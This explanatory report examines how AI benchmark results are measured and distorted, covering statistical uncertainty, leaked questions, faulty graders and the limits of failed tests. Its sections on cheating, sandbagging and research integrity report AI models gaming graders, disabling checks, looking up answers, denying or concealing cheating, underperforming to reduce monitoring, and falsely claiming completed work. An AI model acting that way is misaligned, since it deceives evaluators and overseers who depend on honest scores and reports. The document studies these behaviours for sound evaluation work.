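Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. NDTV reported that within hours it had become the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, which many developers follow. A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited the tests the institutes could run.

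Evaluators could place Kimi K3 on CAISI's cyber scale using a single benchmark, the 41 browser-attack tasks of ExploitBench, because item response theory (IRT) needs only some tasks of known difficulty. But relying on one benchmark made the rating's confidence interval wider than those of the other models. Intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Other things being equal, a rating based on those 41 tasks would have an interval nearly three times as wide as one that also used the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive.

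Even a wide interval accounts only for luck on tasks like these, not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking. The institutes did have some evidence on that from the 32-step simulated network attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The models ranked in the same order on ExploitBench, which makes the rating more believable.

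CAISI's standard error on ExploitBench may be too small. The July assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 ± 0.9%, and the joint assessment two weeks later gave it 24%, a difference of nearly three standard errors. A change in the set-up could also explain the difference. Each task has 16 goals, such as crashing the browser or taking control of it, and an agent that fails at an early goal will probably miss the later ones. CAISI's figures match what the simple formula for standard error gives if testers ran the benchmark three times and counted every goal as independent. Anthropic found that allowing for related results like these can more than triple the standard error on some popular benchmarks.

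Small samples are an even bigger problem for the simulated attack. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two best models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

### Statistical models for scarce data

Agent tests can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so samples this small are common. Both institutes have published methods for getting more information from small samples.

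UK AISI's method for combining scores is HiBayES, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe as suitable even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It arranges results in a hierarchy, grouping repeated attempts by task, tasks by subject, and subjects by broader domain. Results in one part of the hierarchy inform the estimates in the others, an approach statisticians call partial pooling.

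Suppose an agent fails all four of the tasks it tries in one branch of hacking but solves about half of the tasks in the other branches. Taken alone, the four failures give an estimate of 0%, which nobody should believe. Partial pooling pulls the estimate towards the agent's record elsewhere. If that record counts for as much as four attempts with two successes, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{0+2}{4+4}=25\%.$$

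After 40 failures in 40 attempts, the estimate would be $2/44$, or about 5%, because the direct evidence outweighs the other evidence. A full hierarchical model sets the strength of the pull using data on how much results usually differ between branches.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and reports that those that ignore this structure give biased estimates and can show differences between AI models where none exist. The hierarchical models were the most stable when data were scarce. They also take more skill to use, because the tester has to state prior assumptions, which can matter a lot in a sample of ten, and check that the software has found a sound solution.

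The more precise method in AI 800-3 is a related one, generalized linear mixed models. Its precision depends on further assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check.

These statistical models, including CAISI's IRT model, also estimate how hard each question is, which helps testers find faulty ones. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows that GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 AI models in the study. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models, either because models and people struggle with different things or because the writers misjudged their questions. Testers therefore can't rely on the labels in place of a trial run.

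A Bayesian analysis can estimate how likely it is that a model has passed some limit, which an average score alone doesn't show. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that treats a model as worrying once it gets more than 25% on a benchmark. Read strictly, the rule makes 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous, although no test of ordinary size can distinguish the two. If a model gets 24 of 100 questions right, and the tester starts with no strong view either way, there is roughly a 40% chance that its true accuracy is above the limit. If it gets the same score on a longer test, with 480 of 2,000 right, the chance is about 15%.

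## How leaked questions, faulty scoring and cheating distort results

A longer test reduces the effect of chance on a score, but not the effect of errors that consistently raise or lower it. If half the questions were in a model's training data, the model would score too high on 2,000 questions just as it would on 100. Leaked questions raise scores, while faulty scoring often lowers them, especially for the best models. Undetected cheating also raises scores, but cheating that is detected can lower them.

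### Questions that reach the training data

Developers train models on text from much of the public web, which can include a benchmark's own file, forum threads that discuss its questions, and answers from an older model that had memorised them. A developer can search its data for exact runs of words from a benchmark and delete them, but tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026) points out that this search misses every paraphrase.

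The same leak helps a weak model more than a strong one. Suppose a model can solve a share $a$ of a benchmark's questions unaided, and has memorised the answers to a random share $c$. Its score is

$$s=c+(1-c)\,a,$$

which is $c(1-a)$ too high. If 20% of the answers have leaked, a model that could honestly solve 40% of the questions scores 52%, and one that could solve 90% scores 92%. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 40.

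Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for signs of leaked questions in a model's answers. One way is to change the questions slightly. If the pH question from the start of this report used 30 mL of sodium hydroxide instead of 25, the answer would be 4.94, and a model that still wrote 4.76 would probably be reciting a memorized answer.

Testers can also write a held-out twin, a new set of questions of the same kind and difficulty. According to tianpan.co, a twin of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, showed that the scores of twenty models were inflated by up to 16 points. Scores typically drop by 5 to 15 points on a twin, which has to be fairly large to detect such drops. If a model scores 85% on 500 public questions and 78% on 100 new ones, the standard error of the difference is over 4 points, so the 7-point drop could be chance.

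The comparison test must also be as hard as the original. The same blog contrasts a coding model's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified with its 45.9% on a test designed to control contamination. Leaked questions may explain part of that gap, but the second test may also be harder.

Even a closely matched private version of a benchmark can fail to reveal contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training data containing reworded equivalents of test questions also improves performance on held-out questions from the same benchmark. Public and private scores then rise together, although the model may have learned only that benchmark's style of question.

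A third method compares a model's scores on questions written before its training data ends with its scores on questions written afterwards. A drop after that date suggests that the model had seen the older questions. However, *Test of Time* (2026) found that the drop depends on how the questions are worded. It disappeared when a language model transformed the questions, even on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that had previously shown a clear drop. A steady score across the date is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked. *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that reworded copies of test questions also evade other existing detectors, and proposes a new detector for them.

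### Why DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's disagreed

Leaked questions are an obvious possible explanation when a developer's results look better than a government's. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's suite it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI noted that its suite included non-public tests, but did not claim that leaked questions had caused the difference.

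CAISI's scores give mixed evidence on whether leaks inflated DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on public tests. The model trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which is secret, as one would expect if leaks had helped it. But it also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where leaked solutions should have helped because the hacking challenges come from a public platform.

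A comparison with GPT-5.4 mini is also evidence against a large leak that helped only DeepSeek. DeepSeek led the mini model by 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and by 3 on PortBench, the secret test. If leaks had helped DeepSeek much more than the mini model, its lead should have shrunk on PortBench. The comparison can't rule out contamination that affected both models equally.

Real differences between skills could explain much of the pattern. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests but did worse on unfamiliar puzzles and long agent tasks. A model's lag can vary even within hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like a February Claude model on narrow cyber tasks but like one from the previous November on other cyber tests.

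Selective reporting would make such unevenness look like all-round strength. Suppose a model trails a rival by an average of 5 points across 30 benchmarks, and the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points. If its developer publishes only the ten most favourable results, the model will appear about half a point ahead, even if every published figure is true. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, so that score at least seems genuine.

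Uneven skills and a favourable choice of tests are enough to explain the disagreement, but contamination may also have contributed. Measuring its effect would require writing new questions similar in kind and difficulty to those in the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, then testing DeepSeek's model and its American rivals on them.

### Faulty items and faulty graders

Faulty items limit how high an honest model can score. If a share $f$ of the items reject every correct answer, a model that can solve a share $a$ of the benchmark scores only

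$$s=(1-f)\,a,$$

and even a perfect model cannot get more than $1-f$. This is how the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified put the ceiling at about 85% on CAISI's version. It is also why scores on FrontierMath from before and after its June corrections are hard to compare.

If the answer key for a four-option chemistry question marks a wrong option as correct, a model that knows the right answer loses the point, while one that picks at random from the three wrong options has a one in three chance of getting it. Testers who know which keys are wrong can check how often a model gives exactly those wrong answers. A model that does so much more often than chance has probably seen the key.

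Scoring can also be too generous. Automatic tests may pass a patch that the project's maintainers would reject, as METR found with SWE-bench Verified.

AI graders make both kinds of error. If a grader accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $w$ of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy $a$ gets a score of

$$s=t\,a+w\,(1-a).$$

Faulty grading can raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's. If a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model whose true accuracy is 40% will score 44%, and a model whose true accuracy is 90% will score 86.5%.

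Testers can undo the distortion if they know the grader's error rates:

$$a=\frac{s-w}{t-w}.$$

To estimate those rates, testers need human experts to mark a sample of the same answers. If the experts find that the grader accepted 10 of 100 wrong answers, the standard error of $w$ is 3 percentage points, which adds an error of about 2 points to the corrected score of 40%. The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates for every model. If it is more lenient towards long, confident answers, and one model writes more of them, testers need separate error rates for each model. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* sets out a statistical framework for assessing a grader's reliability within the study that uses the grader.

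### Cheating during the test

A model can also get a point without doing the task. CAISI calls this evaluation cheating when the model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers built it. CAISI's *Background* to its work on cheating explains that the model need not break a stated rule, because the score is misleading either way. UK AISI's definition depends more on the task's rules and scope. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

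In late 2025 CAISI searched its old test logs for cheating and found two main kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, for example by looking up a solution online. This can happen even with questions written after the model's training ended. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring software without solving the problem, for example by disabling a check that its code should pass.

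Successful cheating was fairly rare. NIST reported that it occurred in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and in about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software faults, the figure was 4.8%. Cheating raised the average score on each benchmark by the same number of percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, this increase is well below the usual standard error.

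Cheating can, however, raise one model's score by more than the average. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 1 percentage point, through code that passed the tests without a proper fix, while the four other models compared gained none. CAISI also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge without solving it, and none of the guesses worked.

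In a study of its cyber tests published in July 2026, UK AISI found that all five models it examined tried to cheat in some runs. The rates, which include failed attempts, were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

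AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats these rates as lower bounds, because the language model that searched the records may have missed some attempts. Staff also review records by hand before the institute publishes capability results, and as far as the institute knows, this process has not missed any cheating.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little more reliable. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

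The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Earlier research at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, which CAISI cites, found that more capable models generally cheated more. But those researchers deliberately made the tasks impossible, so models could score only by cheating.

The non-profit Center for AI Safety plants opportunities to cheat in its CheatBench tasks. In one task, an agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and the image file contains a clue to where the coordinates are stored. The agent is allowed to notice the clue, but trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports overall scores from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, averaged over ten categories of task.

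The three sets of figures measure different things:

| Source | What it counted | Range |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Runs solved by cheating, by benchmark and type of cheating | 0.1–4.8% |
| AISI | Runs with an attempt to cheat, by model | 7.8–14.1% |
| Phan and colleagues | Mainly attempts to use planted opportunities, by model | 11.2–77.9% |

Grok's cheating score of 78% on CheatBench can't be applied to ordinary benchmarks, partly because some CheatBench tasks leave an honest agent almost no chance of success. In one, the agent has to count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye, and the checking program rejects the true number. One of the ten categories measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion, rather than cheating. The average also hides large differences between categories. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematics runs but scored no more than 20% in any other category.

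Small changes to the set-up had large effects, so a cheating rate, like a capability score, applies only to a model in a particular set-up. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases in Meta's own software and 96.6% in a general-purpose scaffold.

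### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Once testers have caught a model cheating, they still have to decide how to score the run. In June 2026 this decision mattered more than anything else in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, depended on what it did with those runs:

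| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheated runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if the tester leaves them out. A cheated run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so even if the tester has caught every cheat, these runs show only that the honest success rate is between 30% and 70%.

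Counting runs in which a model cheats as failures makes sense for a leaderboard, because it gives no reward for cheating. A security official might worry that the resulting score understates the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the work. When METR instead left such runs out, it had no data for several long tasks that would have been the most useful for measuring the model's limits.

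The choice would also change the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's account before publication, because METR had received sensitive information for the evaluation. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

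### What the remedies cost

Reading the records is the most direct way to catch cheating, but it takes a long time. UK AISI staff analysed 6,390 records for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, many of them dozens of pages long. If the records averaged 24 pages, a person reading one page a minute would need over 2,500 hours to read them all, or more than a year of full-time work.

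CAISI therefore has language models read the transcripts first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several models receive the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred, and the system combines the ratings. People then check the successful cheats before CAISI reports them.

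That human check is essential when cheating is rare. Suppose 3 of 1,000 runs contain a successful cheat, and the reviewers flag all 3 but also 2% of the honest runs. Staff then have 23 records to read instead of 1,000, but 20 of them are false alarms, so a tester who failed every flagged run would mostly be failing honest ones. Neither people nor machines can reliably spot an answer that the model memorised in training, because the record may look the same as if the model had known the subject.

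Testers can also remove the opportunity to cheat by restricting internet access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that the centre now runs coding tests offline and, in cyber tests, lets agents access only software packages and approved websites. These restrictions make the tests less realistic, because programmers and hackers use the internet.

Clear rules in the prompt take less work, but they have to prohibit cheating without blocking legitimate research. CAISI found that it had never told agents not to look up Cybench solutions. Its CVE-Bench rules were too strict because they banned agents from looking up any extra information, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. CAISI has since rewritten both sets of rules.

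Held-out items protect well against leaks into training data, but much less well against cheating. The highest cheating rate CAISI found was on CVE-Bench, an unpublished internal benchmark that includes private tasks. Their protection against leaks also weakens as testers send the questions to companies' servers, so an institute that relies on held-out items has to keep paying experts to write and check new ones.

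Repeated audits can find both faulty items and new loopholes if auditors check the right results. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. Checking only failures will miss tests that accept bad work, so auditors should also examine a random sample of passes. If two experts each spent an hour on every one of the benchmark's 500 problems, a full audit would take 1,000 hours of expert time.

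Every correction to a benchmark also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Testers can rerun older models on the corrected items, but this costs money and works only while companies still offer those models.

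## What a failed test shows about a model's limits

When an agent fails to repair a bug, the tester learns only that it did not do so with that prompt, scaffold and budget. A successful repair is stronger evidence because it shows that the agent can repair that bug, provided it did not cheat. Copying the repair from a website, for example, demonstrates a different skill. Even a repair made without cheating does not show how often the agent would succeed again.

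Governments often need to establish that a model cannot do something, which is harder than showing that it can. A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it can't carry out a cyber attack, using tests the model failed as evidence. In November 2024 AISI published a template for "inability" arguments of this kind.

Repeated failures are more informative than one. If a model fails all $n$ independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

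$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails every one of a series of independent attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is 26% after ten attempts and 3% after a hundred. If the true rate is 2%, a tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes fifty has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

A failed test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the test would very probably have found the ability. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. A failure lowers that chance to 29% if the test would reveal the ability 60% of the time, and to 5% if the test would reveal it 95% of the time. Repeating the test doesn't help if the same flaw in the set-up spoils every attempt.

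### Other explanations for failure

Before calling a failure a limit, an evaluator has to exclude at least five other explanations:

| Explanation | How an evaluator can check |
|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Reproduce a score the developer has published, then improve the prompts and scaffold until scores stop rising |
| Refusal | Search the records for refusals, and repeat the test on a version with reduced safeguards |
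| Faulty item | Confirm that an expert can solve the task in the same environment and that the scorer accepts the solution |
| Too small a budget | Raise the token limit until extra tokens stop producing new successes |
| Deliberate underperformance | Train the model briefly on correct examples from the test and see whether its score jumps |

Some of these checks are more conclusive than others. An expert's solution proves that a task is possible, but testing more scaffolds can't prove that no better scaffold exists. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points with a different scaffold.

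Some government tests also contain faulty tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a UK AISI cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake. One model kept trying until its activity set off a security alert. No model could have solved the task, so this model's failure was not evidence about its hacking ability.

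### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of tests

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is the hardest explanation to rule out because the test record can look just as it would if the model lacked the ability. A person could instruct a model to do badly, or the model could do so without being told to. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report suggests a model might underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

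The UK institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a test of how well evaluators could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. One internal team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team used ten methods to try to identify which ones. Reading the transcripts and questioning the models largely failed. Examining the models' internal activity worked better but also produced false alarms.

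Training on the test itself was the most effective remedy for underperformance. A single correct example restored full performance in every underperforming model. But models that weren't holding back also improved, so a jump in score doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Outside testers often lack the access needed for this training, and it may be impossible to write a perfect example for messy, open-ended tasks.

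Detectors that read a model's internal signals also vary from model to model and carry over poorly to other kinds of deception, according to research that *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews.

Psychologists can detect people who fake memory problems by looking for scores below chance. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 200 four-option questions should get about 25% right, with a standard error of 3 points. A score of 15% would be very unlikely by chance, and suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to do badly. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a score at or above chance doesn't rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming.

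A model that underperforms only in tests must be able to recognise them. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and that the company thinks this may happen more consistently than researchers realise. However, what models write about being tested is unreliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

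None of this shows how often released models hold back. The models in the UK exercise were artificial, and the institute thinks a model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor models' behaviour are weakening. An evaluator can usually report no sign of deliberate underperformance, but can rarely rule it out.

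### Fifteen open problems from national laboratories

The strongest recent evidence of a limit comes from *Into the Unknown* (Kim, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers had nine AI agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories, who had written the original papers, each proposed a direction that nobody had yet pursued. Because there was no reference answer, the researchers graded the agents' papers on conditions that the scientists had approved in advance.

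In one task, the agent had to improve a method for calculating the energy of atoms in metals by inventing a better description of each atom's surroundings. The best outcome the scientist specified was to match the existing method's accuracy with no more than half the training data.

None of the agents' 135 papers met every condition for success, though the agents had substantial computing power, no imposed time limit and up to five retries. Of the 135, 114 failed the integrity check, which tests whether a paper truthfully describes the work behind it. The 21 that passed came from GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). Only one of the 21, by Astra, also included everything the task required, but it did not meet all the scientist's conditions for success.

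The scoring was very strict. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-analysed the released judgments, which cover about 79 criteria per paper. An agent that met each criterion with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, would meet all of them in only

$$0.99^{79}\approx 45\%$$

of its papers. Astra met 98% of the integrity criteria and 84% of the criteria specific to each research direction, so it came much closer than a score of zero suggests. Strictness doesn't explain the results of the weaker agents, though. Six of the nine had no paper that met even 90% of the integrity criteria.

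The study also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many papers by scientists would have met every condition, or whether all the scientific targets are achievable. For example, half the training data may not be enough for the metals problem. But 128 papers lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments, and an agent could have produced those regardless of the scientific results.

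**The judge was GPT-6 Astra**, which therefore graded its own papers as well as its rivals'. It judged each paper four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the four judgments agreed that it was. To check the grading, Kim and colleagues showed the original scientists anonymised papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They then compared the scientists' criticisms with the judge's verdicts:

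| Subject of the scientists' comments | Criticisms | Covered by the grading criteria | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The judge matched the scientists on whether papers achieved their goals, but it caught fewer than half of the scientists' criticisms about quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method, while the judge rated the summary as adequate. The comparison is weaker evidence of whether the judge is too harsh, because a judge that failed every paper on every criterion would have matched every criticism the criteria covered.

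The scientists did not directly assess the integrity verdicts, so the figure of 114 needs other support. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity, including 7 of the 24 that Astra had failed, and failed one of the 6 that Astra had passed. If the same proportions held for all 135 papers, more than 80 would still fail. This is a rough estimate from a small, non-random sample, but it suggests that most of the papers had real integrity problems even if 114 is too high.

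### Ability, or honesty and care

The integrity failures look mostly like carelessness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the most common problem was a paper that didn't match the work done. A paper might report 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when there were nine. Signs of blatant cheating, such as typing in a result instead of computing it, were rare.

They also traced individual numbers back to the agents' files. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that the baseline method had achieved. The other six numbers were missing from the files, though some may have come from earlier literature.

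Carelessness also affected how the agents checked their work. Kim and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had treated a limited check as proof of a broader claim. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned experiments at two settings but scheduled some of them at only one. It then built its completion check from the faulty schedule, so the check showed all 41 experimental runs as complete, although four planned runs were missing.

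Some of the other cases were worse than careless. The judge found false claims of completed work in 68 papers. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise, agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew they were doing it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had earlier raised similar concerns in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, listing choosing unsuitable benchmarks and leaking test data among the ways automated research systems could fail.

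However, honesty and care would not have been enough to meet the scientific targets. Astra's papers were by far the most honest, yet 9 of its 15 missed the targets, as many as for each of Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which had no papers that passed the integrity check. This comparison may overstate how well the Claude models did, since a paper that misreports its results can appear to have met a target. An agent's longer runs also did not meet a larger share of the criteria than its shorter ones.

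It is harder to tell whether the agents lacked scientific ability or stopped too early. GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently working on the metals problem, found that its method had missed a target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. It then wrote the paper instead of trying a new approach. In 34 of the 64 runs, the researchers found that the agent recognised a shortfall but didn't go back to fix it.

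A smaller study by Kirgis and colleagues left the same question open. They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents handled the engineering competently, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. R&D World reports that the researchers were unsure whether the cause was "a lack of creativity, poor judgment, or epistemic lock-in". The study also required the agents to produce a paper whatever they found, which may encourage them to overstate their results.

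Agents may take more care when the set-up requires it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents kept a ledger linking each reported number to its source file. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The experiment had no comparison group without a ledger, so the ledger's effect is uncertain. The agents were good at finding errors when they could run the code, but they produced few new ideas.

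Carelessness therefore better explains the failed integrity checks, and a lack of ability or persistence better explains the missed scientific targets. The distinction matters because a competent supervisor could catch a misplaced number or ask for a missing file, but would find it harder to supply a new idea. The study is good evidence that these agents could not reliably do such research alone, but much weaker evidence about what a scientist could achieve with their help.

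### How quickly limits expire

Forecasts of benchmark progress have often been too low, even when they came from people who knew the tests well. Astra nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier sooner than the benchmark's makers had expected. The UK institute, AISI, estimated in 2025 how fast time horizons on cyber tasks were growing, but by May 2026 it said that they were doubling faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. If a time horizon doubles every four months instead of every eight, it grows from one hour to eight in a year, instead of to just under three.

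The shape of the ability curve helps explain why such forecasts fail. On CAISI's rating scale, American models gained about 58 points a month by the rough estimate from its May figures. Suppose a new benchmark consists of tasks rated 600 points above the best model. If the model's successors keep improving at that steady rate, the best score will be:

| Months after launch | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
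| Score | 3% | 19% | 64% | 93% |

A straight line through the first two scores would predict 35% after a year, but the model would score 64%. A benchmark with a very low score can therefore be a year from being largely solved, even without any acceleration.

The opposing view is that models improve faster on benchmarks than at useful work. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed an automatic programming test. Some models beat experts on written questions, but novices who used them did not clearly do better in the laboratory. Astra did well on FrontierMath but did not produce one paper that satisfied a national-laboratory scientist. Mathematical problems with checkable answers are useful for training as well as testing, so developers can quickly raise models' scores on them without comparable gains in open-ended research.

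Both views can be right, because they concern different kinds of task. Limits on short tasks with clear answers have lasted only months. Limits on long, loosely specified work seem to last longer, but models are improving there too. In the national-laboratory study, Claude Opus 5 met 67% of the research-specific criteria and 60% of the integrity criteria. Its successor, Opus 5.5, met 80% and 90%.

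Older negative results need a date when cited. The UK institute found in late 2025 that agents struggled to complete plasmid designs. That result is a good reason to run the test again, but weak evidence about models released a year later.

### How to state a limit

"AI can't do scientific research" is too broad for any test to support. A defensible claim specifies the model, the date, the set-up, the budget, the range of tasks and the degree of confidence. For the national-laboratory study, it might be:

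In tests published in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra attempted 15 open problems in computational science and wrote no paper that met every condition. It worked alone in OpenAI's Codex software, with substantial computing power, no imposed time limit and up to five retries. Another instance of Astra graded the papers. If the problems are typical of their kind, Astra's success rate on such problems with this setup is probably below 18%.

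The 18% comes from the formula for repeated failures, with $n=15$. It accounts only for chance, so the claim should come with a list of the other explanations the evaluators excluded. Refusal is unlikely here, since Astra wrote all 15 papers. A shortage of computing power is also unlikely. However, Astra's typical run lasted only 1.3 hours, and a scaffold that made it keep working might have produced better papers. The study did not test for deliberate underperformance, and nobody has shown that every target is achievable.

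Confidence that AI models cannot do a task should be higher when several teams have tried hard with different scaffolds and all failed. It should fall when a new model comes out, someone finds a better scaffold, or an existing model gets a much larger budget. An evaluator can list these events in advance as reasons to repeat the test, so officials who rely on the claim know when it is out of date.

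## How benchmark results trigger companies' safety thresholds

AI companies use claims about what a model can't do to decide how carefully to handle it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company should add safeguards. If a model is below a threshold, the company can release it with lighter protection. A model's failure on a biology test can therefore affect whether a company builds filters, restricts access or delays a launch.

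### The rule-out argument

It would be too dangerous to test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon by having a novice try. Testers use easier and safer tasks that anyone making the weapon would have to manage, such as working out why a cell culture died. If the model fails these tasks, the company argues that it can't help a novice make the weapon either, and so hasn't reached the threshold.

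OpenAI's formal procedure includes this argument. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tells staff to choose an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance, a score that would suggest the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. If a model stays below these scores, an internal safety group may conclude that it hasn't crossed the capability threshold and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model.

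Passing the easy tasks doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Let $d$ be the chance, before the test, that the model can do the feared act. Let $t$ be the chance that a model with that ability passes the test, and $h$ the chance that a model without it passes. After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability is

$$\frac{d\,t}{d\,t+(1-d)\,h}.$$

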